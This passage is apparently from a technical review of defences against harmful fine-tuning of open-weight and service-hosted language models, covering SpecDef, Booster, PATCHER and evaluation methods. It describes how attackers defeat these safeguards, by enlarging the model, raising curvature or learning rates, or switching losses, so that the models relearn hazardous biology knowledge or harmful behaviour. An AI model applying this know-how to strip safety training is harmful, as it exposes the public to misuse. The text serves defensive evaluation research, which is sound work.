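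In a neural network, curvature depends on the singular values of the weight matrices. A matrix can magnify a signal by up to its largest singular value, so a large value in one layer can magnify the effect of changes in others. Rosati and colleagues prove that the largest curvature of the loss is at least the product of a chosen weight matrix's largest singular value and factors that depend on the surrounding layers. Those factors can be small or zero if the main directions of neighbouring layers don't line up.

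### SpecDef

SpecDef (spectral deformation) enlarges the top singular values in a few layers and compensates elsewhere to keep the model's outputs the same. The theory guarantees that outputs change only through rounding errors and that the largest curvature exceeds a level the developer chooses, provided the alignment factors aren't zero. Benchmark scores moved by at most one point even when Rosati and colleagues multiplied the singular values by a billion.

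Rosati and colleagues tested SpecDef on a version of Llama-3.1-8B from which another method had removed hazardous biology knowledge. At the highest of five learning rates, the model relearned this knowledge to above 60% accuracy within about 130 steps under each of ten earlier defences. With SpecDef at a multiplier of 10,000, every run at every learning rate diverged. Rosati and colleagues count this as success because an attacker can't use a broken model.

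A weak setting can speed up the attack, because larger gradients make learning faster as long as training doesn't diverge. In harmful fine-tuning at the lowest learning rate, a multiplier of 1,000 cut the average run from 293 steps to 33, and the average harmfulness at the end was still above the attacker's target.

SpecDef also blocks harmless training, because it raises the curvature for every kind of data. This makes it unsuitable for a fine-tuning service, whose customers pay to train the model. Applying it to published weights would remove one of the main reasons to publish them.

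### The limit theorem

The limit applies to methods that slow training by raising the largest curvature without changing the model's outputs. Rosati and colleagues first prove that only the weight matrices can make this curvature arbitrarily large. Their proof covers feed-forward networks with bounded inputs and activation functions that don't greatly magnify signals. They extend it to other common architectures under further technical assumptions.

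They then prove that an attacker who knows about the defence can undo it by using a larger model. If the largest singular value is $M$, a model about $k$ times as large can compute the same outputs with a largest singular value of only $M^{1/k}$. A value of one million falls to 1,000 in a model twice the size and to 100 in one three times the size. The developer can square $M$ with almost no effort, but the attacker only has to double $k$ to bring the largest singular value back down to $M^{1/k}$.

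Undoing the defence can still take substantial computing resources. For a model with 360 million weights and SpecDef in every layer, the attacker needed a model about 4 times as large to undo a multiplier of 100,000, and about 10 times as large for 10 million. In the slowest case, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. Rosati and colleagues conclude that such defences can prevent accidental misuse and deter attackers with little skill or computing power, but not well-resourced ones.

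### Methods that shrink the harmful gradient

Booster does nearly the opposite of SpecDef. It flattens the harmful loss instead of trying to raise the largest curvature, so the limit theorem doesn't cover it. In their main text, Rosati and colleagues extend the result to any open-weight method that maximises the time needed for harmful training, which is broader than what they prove. They are more careful in the appendix, where they say that the framework does not rule out earlier defences as a class.

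Their measurements support the narrower reading. The weight spectra of earlier defences closely matched the original model's, so those defences weren't raising curvature through the weights. When three of them resisted training, it was by entering a region with very small gradients, which Booster also aims for.

An attacker can offset a flatter harmful loss by raising the learning rate. If the loss had a tenth of its normal slope everywhere, plain gradient descent with a learning rate ten times higher would follow the same path. This workaround fails only if the loss stays sharp enough in other directions that training diverges at the higher learning rate.

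Rosati and colleagues also attacked seven defended models by moderately increasing curvature. Without the attack, these models had not reached 60% accuracy on hazardous biology in about 510 steps. With it, six of the seven passed 60% on average, taking between 23 and 196 steps. An undefended model also sped up, from 100 steps to 20, so part of the effect does not depend on the defences. None of the seven used Booster, but a developer who publishes a Booster-trained model should expect the same kind of attack.

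In a fine-tuning service, the user controls only the data and can't enlarge the model or change its curvature, so neither the theorem nor the attack applies. The theorem also doesn't cover gradient routing, because that method's protection comes from missing knowledge, which faster training doesn't supply.

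## Testing whether the protection lasts

The proofs about curvature don't establish how long any particular defence lasts, so researchers have to measure this by attacking the defended model. One measurement isn't enough, because protection can weaken as the attacker uses more data. On SST-2, Booster's protection weakened so much between 1,000 and 2,500 fine-tuning examples that testing only the smaller dataset would have made it look much stronger than it is.

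In 2024, Qi, Wei and colleagues showed that such tests can easily mislead. They ran new attacks on two defences for open weights, TAR and RepNoise. RepNoise pushes a model's activations on harmful answers towards random noise. Zloczower and colleagues report that conclusions from the original evaluations no longer held after a change to the random seed, training software, learning-rate schedule, prompt template or fine-tuning data. An attacker could make any of these changes without knowing which defence the developer had used. Huang and colleagues mention the finding in the Booster paper but describe the failures as corner cases.

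### An evaluation procedure

A defender can test a defence in the following order:

1. Fix the setting. For a fine-tuning service, the provider can test up to the longest job it accepts. For published weights, a test can only sample what an attacker might do.
2. Build the defence, then freeze it. Choose its settings with data that appears in neither the attack nor the final test.
3. Train an undefended model on the same data in the same way. Its refusals should come from the same examples as the defended model's. Otherwise the comparison mixes the effect of the defence with the effect of extra refusal training.
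4. Continue both runs well past the point at which the undefended model becomes harmful, and save checkpoints at widening intervals, such as after 10, 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 steps.
5. Repeat both runs with other learning rates, harmful shares and random seeds, changing one at a time.
6. At every checkpoint, measure harmfulness on unseen requests and capability on both general questions and the user's task. For a model trained with gradient routing, measure how much training it takes to relearn the deleted knowledge.
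7. Plot harmfulness and capability against the amount of training, with the defended and undefended models on the same axes.

Zloczower and colleagues take their rule for the length of training from research on adversarial inputs. Carlini and colleagues recommended in 2019 that researchers check whether doubling the number of attack steps makes an attack more successful. They argued that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

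Early checkpoints in a long run can overstate how much training an attacker needs. Many training schedules start with a tiny learning rate and raise it gradually. In Zloczower and colleagues' experiments, the rate rose over the first 337 steps, so at step 33 it was about a tenth of its peak. An attacker who planned a 33-step run would raise the rate sooner and make more progress in the same number of steps. Finding the shortest successful attack therefore requires separate short runs, each with its own schedule.

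Varying the share of harmful examples in the fine-tuning data is informative only where it substantially changes how harmful the undefended model becomes. When Lu and colleagues raised the share from 5% to 30% on Llama3.1-8B, the undefended model's harmful score rose only from 67.9 to 74.3, because 5% had already done most of the damage. A test on that model should include shares well below 5%.

How to combine results across seeds depends on who is fine-tuning the model. Someone who holds the weights can repeat an attack and keep the most harmful result. If each attempt has a one-in-three chance of success, at least one of five attempts will succeed 87% of the time, so the defender should report the worst run. A careless customer trains only once, so the average better measures that risk.

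Test requests should also include any trigger in the attack data. In Lu and colleagues' trigger-word test, the Booster model's harmful score was 1.6 on ordinary requests but 63.2 on requests with the trigger, barely below the undefended model's 65.7.

### Reading the curves

| Harmfulness of the defended model | Capability | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Rises with the undefended model's and ends at the same level | Steady | The defence has no effect on this attack |
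| Rises later but ends at the same level | Steady | The defence only delays the attack |
| Levels off below the undefended model's | Steady | Partial protection, or a slow rise that the test cut short |
| Rises | Falls | The attacker gets a harmful but less able model |
| Rises, then falls | Falls sharply | The training has broken the model |
| Stays low | Low from the start | The defence damaged the model before release |
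| Stays low, as does the undefended model's | Steady | The attack was too weak to test the defence |

A delay is easiest to see on a plot of harm against amount of training with a logarithmic horizontal axis. If a defence doubles the training needed to reach every level of harm, every point on the curve moves right by the same distance. A provider can use the size of that shift to work out how much larger a job it can safely accept.

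Purely harmful training can damage any model, so a fall in the defended model's capability should also be compared with the undefended model's curve. Only the additional fall in the defended model is evidence for the defence.

### Six defences under continued training

Zloczower and colleagues ran a test of this kind on six defences. They first reviewed fifteen methods and concluded that each protects against a limited model of the attacker. Nothing forces an attacker who has the weights to stay within that model. Some methods train refusals to survive small changes in the weights or activations. Others remove information from the activations, simulate a short attack, or link harmful learning to a loss of general ability.

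The six defences tested included Booster and Vaccine. VAA trains the model to refuse harmful requests while making small changes to its weights, and concentrates on the examples the model forgets most easily. SAM-unlearning also uses small weight changes, but trains the model to forget harmful answers. CTRAP and SDD aim to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. CTRAP simulates a step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the resulting model to output an error message in ordinary conversation. SDD trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but unrelated text.

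Zloczower and colleagues applied each defence to Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B. They then used LoRA to fine-tune the defended and undefended models on 9,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails, with three passes at each of three learning rates. This gave 72 defended runs and 12 undefended ones. At 21 checkpoints in each run, an automated judge scored answers to 1,000 unseen harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1, based on how useful they would be to the person asking. The researchers measured capability as the average accuracy across four sets of multiple-choice questions, with 600 questions in total.

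Harmfulness was higher at the end than at release in all 72 defended runs, with an average rise of 0.372 and a range of 0.022 to 0.520. This count is weaker evidence than the comparison with the undefended models, because a rise from only 0.01 to 0.03 would also count. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models, including Booster's, ended between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

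Other runs ended differently. The table gives four examples at the highest learning rate.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | 0.013 to 0.393 | 0.451 to 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.028 to 0.521 | 0.574 to 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 to 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 to 0.378 |

With Vaccine, the attack made the model more capable as well as more harmful. CTRAP should have made the model collapse, but the model lost only about seven points of accuracy. VAA on Qwen3 did deny the attacker a useful model. Its accuracy was 0.255, which is close to guessing because most of the questions have four options.

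VAA on Zephyr is the one clear exception to the pattern, and its harmfulness stayed just as low at the other two learning rates. But the defence had already lowered capability from 0.664 to 0.425 before the attack began. If guessing scores about 0.25, the model had lost more than half of its original advantage over guessing. The judge rates how useful an answer is, so harmfulness may be low partly because the model is weaker.

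Zloczower and colleagues conclude that current defences mostly delay harmful fine-tuning. Their curves suggest that the delay was often short, since in most defended runs harmfulness rose during the first of the three training passes, as it did in the undefended model. They didn't measure whether the models had left the region that each defence protects, so their explanation of the failures is plausible but untested.

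The attack was much harsher than the one in the Booster paper. It trained each model on 27,000 harmful examples, counting repeats, while Booster's standard test used 100 harmful examples over 20 passes, or 2,000 counting repeats. The results therefore better reflect what happens when someone sets out to break a published model than when a customer uploads a few bad examples by mistake.

The study is also limited by its use of a single seed for each run and the same dataset and loss for all the attacks. Longer training repeated the same 9,000 examples, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of more varied data. Zloczower and colleagues chose the settings of four defences partly by their accuracy on the same 600 questions used to measure capability, so that measure is less independent for those four. Booster and CTRAP didn't go through that selection. Since Booster is sensitive to its settings,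 a better-tuned version might have lasted longer. VAA on Zephyr might also fail under a longer attack.

### Why Booster scored 14.6 in one paper and 62.3 in another

With 10% harmful data, Booster's average harmful score over the same four tasks was 14.6 in the original paper and 62.3 in experiments by Lu and colleagues, whose setup differed in several ways.

| | Huang and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
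|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama2-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
| LoRA rank | 32 | 16 |
| LoRA scaling constant | 4 | 16 |
| Batch size | 10 | 32 |
| Steps on most tasks | 2,000 | About 625 |
| Average harmful score, undefended | 30.0 | 70.7 |
| Average harmful score, Booster | 14.6 | 62.3 |

The undefended scores show that the second attack was much more effective. Booster still did worse in relative terms, cutting the score by 12% instead of 51%. A stronger attack might explain this. In the original experiments with 2,500 examples, the undefended model scored 75.3 and the Booster model scored 50.9, which is closer to the later result. But undefended scores level off in the seventies, so two attacks with similar undefended scores can differ greatly in strength.

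The LoRA settings may matter more than they appear to. LoRA normally multiplies its addition to the weights by the scaling constant divided by the rank. That factor is 1/8 in the original setup and 1 in the later one, so the same change in LoRA's trained parameters alters the model's weights about eight times as much in the later setup. Lu and colleagues used the same learning rate and about a third as many steps, which offsets only part of the difference.

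The same factor could have made Booster's simulated step too large. Lu and colleagues kept the official settings, including a step length of 0.1. If they also used their LoRA scaling when training the Booster model to refuse, that step would have changed the weights as much as a step of 0.8 in the original setup. Huang and colleagues had found that a step of 0.5 made Booster much worse than no defence. Repeating the later experiment with a shorter simulated step would show whether the step size explains the failure.

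The choice of Llama3.1-8B can't be the whole explanation, because Booster also did badly on the other two models that Lu and colleagues tested. With 20% harmful data, it lowered the harmful score only from 70.1 to 67.7 on Qwen2.5-7B and from 70.3 to 58.9 on Gemma1.1-7B. In the original paper, it had worked well on other Qwen and Gemma models with 10% harmful data. Some of Lu and colleagues' Qwen figures may be copying errors, because at 10% harmful data Booster's harmful score and accuracy are identical to those for Llama to two decimal places, and three of Vaccine's four harmful scores also match.

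The ranking of tasks also changed. Booster helped least on AlpacaEval in the original paper, but Lu and colleagues found their largest reduction on that task, from 74.2 to 54.3. Booster had no effect on GSM8K, with a score of 71.5 against 71.1.

Lu and colleagues were promoting a rival defence, SBR, and had less reason to tune Booster carefully. But *Antibody* also promotes a rival, and in its rerun on Llama-2-7B, Booster worked fairly well. Booster most likely protects models in setups close to its original one, but not reliably in others.

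### Booster when the attacker trains all the weights

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tests Booster more fairly in one respect, because the researchers tried 16 combinations of its settings and kept the best. That combination used a simulated step of 0.02, a fifth of the default. Their own defence, PATCHER, simulates much longer attacks than Booster does.

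In the main test, the attacker trained all the weights of a small Qwen model on 200 harmful examples and 800 maths problems. A judge model then rated answers to three sets of harmful requests, and an attack counted as successful if the answer got the worst possible rating. The table gives the average success rate over the three sets, for this model and two larger ones.

| Model | Ordinary refusal training | Booster | PATCHER |
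|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51% | 55% | 21% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 53% | 28% |
| Llama3-8B | 77% | 77% | 46% |

Booster made no clear difference on any of the three. On Qwen2.5-1.5B it looks slightly harmful, but its results varied by about four to seven points across the five seeds.

The researchers also attacked the Qwen2.5-1.5B models with a rank-32 LoRA. At the lower of two learning rates, 0.4% of attacks succeeded on the Booster model and 1.3% on the model with ordinary refusal training. The attack hardly worked on either model, so Booster's low rate is not good evidence of protection. At a learning rate five times as high, the success rates were 62.7% for Booster and 67.5% for ordinary refusal training.

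Booster also appeared to make the user's task harder to learn. At the lower learning rate, accuracy on GSM8K was 8.0% with Booster and 16.0% without it. Huang and colleagues had found no such drop in accuracy. The researchers suggest that a penalty making a model less sensitive to small weight changes might also make it less responsive to a small LoRA. They also found that accuracy with PATCHER was somewhat lower under LoRA than when training all the weights.

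### PATCHER's longer simulated attacks

PATCHER alternates between attack and defence. In the attack stage, it fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, $\delta$. In the defence stage, it trains the original model for 1,000 steps to refuse both as it is and with that change added. With $f$ for the loss on refusals, as in Booster's objective, the loss in this stage is

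$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, f(w + \delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, f(w)$$

The cycle runs 15 times so that $\delta$ keeps up with the changing model. Booster simulates one step and tries to make the harmful loss fall less, while PATCHER simulates hundreds of steps and trains the model to refuse afterwards.

Reusing $\delta$ makes this practical. The 15 cycles take 4,500 attack steps and 15,000 defence steps, whereas a fresh 300-step attack before every defence step would take 4.5 million attack steps. PATCHER took 2.25 hours, compared with 1 hour for ordinary refusal training and 3.32 hours for Booster. Refreshing $\delta$ more often improved protection. On AdvBench, one of the three sets of requests, attacks succeeded 18.2% of the time when $\delta$ was refreshed every 1,000 steps, the default, and 8.8% when it was refreshed every 200.

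The theory behind PATCHER compares the gradient it trains on with the exact gradient for surviving a real attack. If the real attack takes $T$ steps and the simulated one takes $T_{\text{sim}}$, which is no longer, then for small learning rates $\eta$ the relative error is at most about

$$\eta\left[C_h T + C_f\, G\,(T - T_{\text{sim}})\right]$$

Here $C_h$ and $C_f$ are upper bounds on the curvature of the harmful and refusal losses, and $G$ is an upper bound on the length of the harmful gradient relative to the refusal gradient. The second term shrinks as the simulated attack gets longer, and it disappears when the simulated attack is as long as the real one. The first term remains and grows with the length of the real attack, which the attacker chooses. The proof also assumes that the defender simulates the attack with the attacker's data and learning rate.

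The experiments partly fit the theory. Simulated attacks of 50 steps gave little protection. Increasing them to 300 steps helped a lot, but further increases brought smaller gains. The researchers suggest that the simulated and real attacks diverge because they use different data, so extra steps no longer make the simulation more realistic.

PATCHER kept its advantage when the attack trained for longer on a fixed dataset, but other changes weakened it. The next table shows average attack success on Qwen2.5-1.5B after each of five of these changes. The researchers describe all but the first as adaptive attacks, which someone might try after learning about PATCHER.

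| Change to the attack | Ordinary refusal training | Booster | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples from another collection | 57% | 58% | 48% |
| Learning rate five times as high | 80% | 82% | 64% |
| Different optimiser | 56% | 55% | 45% |
| First different loss | 21% | 80% | 28% |
| Second different loss | 41% | 71% | 42% |

With the two different losses, PATCHER was no better than ordinary refusal training, and Booster was far worse. The protection also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew.

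The size of PATCHER's main result depends heavily on the judge. With the original judge, Qwen3-Max, PATCHER cut average attack success by 59% compared with ordinary refusal training. With four other judge models, the reduction was only 22–27%. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* presents the result as confirmed because all five judges ranked PATCHER first, but a reduction of about a quarter is much more modest. A person who labelled 650 of the answers agreed with about three-quarters of Qwen3-Max's "fully harmful" ratings.

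Zloczower and colleagues anticipate this kind of reply and argue that a defender can't win by simulating longer attacks, because an attacker who has the released model can train it for even longer. PATCHER's results don't refute that argument for published weights. They are more promising for a fine-tuning service, where the provider can cap the length and learning rate of every job and simulate attacks up to those limits. PATCHER is a defence for open weights, so this would be a new use for it.

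The problem also occurs outside language models. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* that pre-release defences, mostly for image models, often lost much of their effect when the real attack differed from the simulated one.

### Projection methods

Zloczower and colleagues, Lu and colleagues, and PATCHER's developers didn't test any methods that project gradients during fine-tuning. The results discussed here for SPF, GuardSpace and OGPSA all come from the groups that developed those methods. Other groups have tested SafeGrad and AsFT, but as competitors to methods of their own. SafeGrad, for example, did much worse in the SPARD paper's comparison than in its developers' experiments.

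A fine-tuning service is the right place to test whether gradient projection lasts. The provider should keep the projection on throughout the longest job it allows, and vary the data, learning rate and share of harmful examples. It should also record how far each weight update moves along the protected directions after the optimiser has rescaled the gradient. If harmfulness rises while that movement stays close to zero, the harm is coming from weight changes outside those directions. If the movement grows too, the projection isn't being applied as intended, and the provider can fix that before judging the method.
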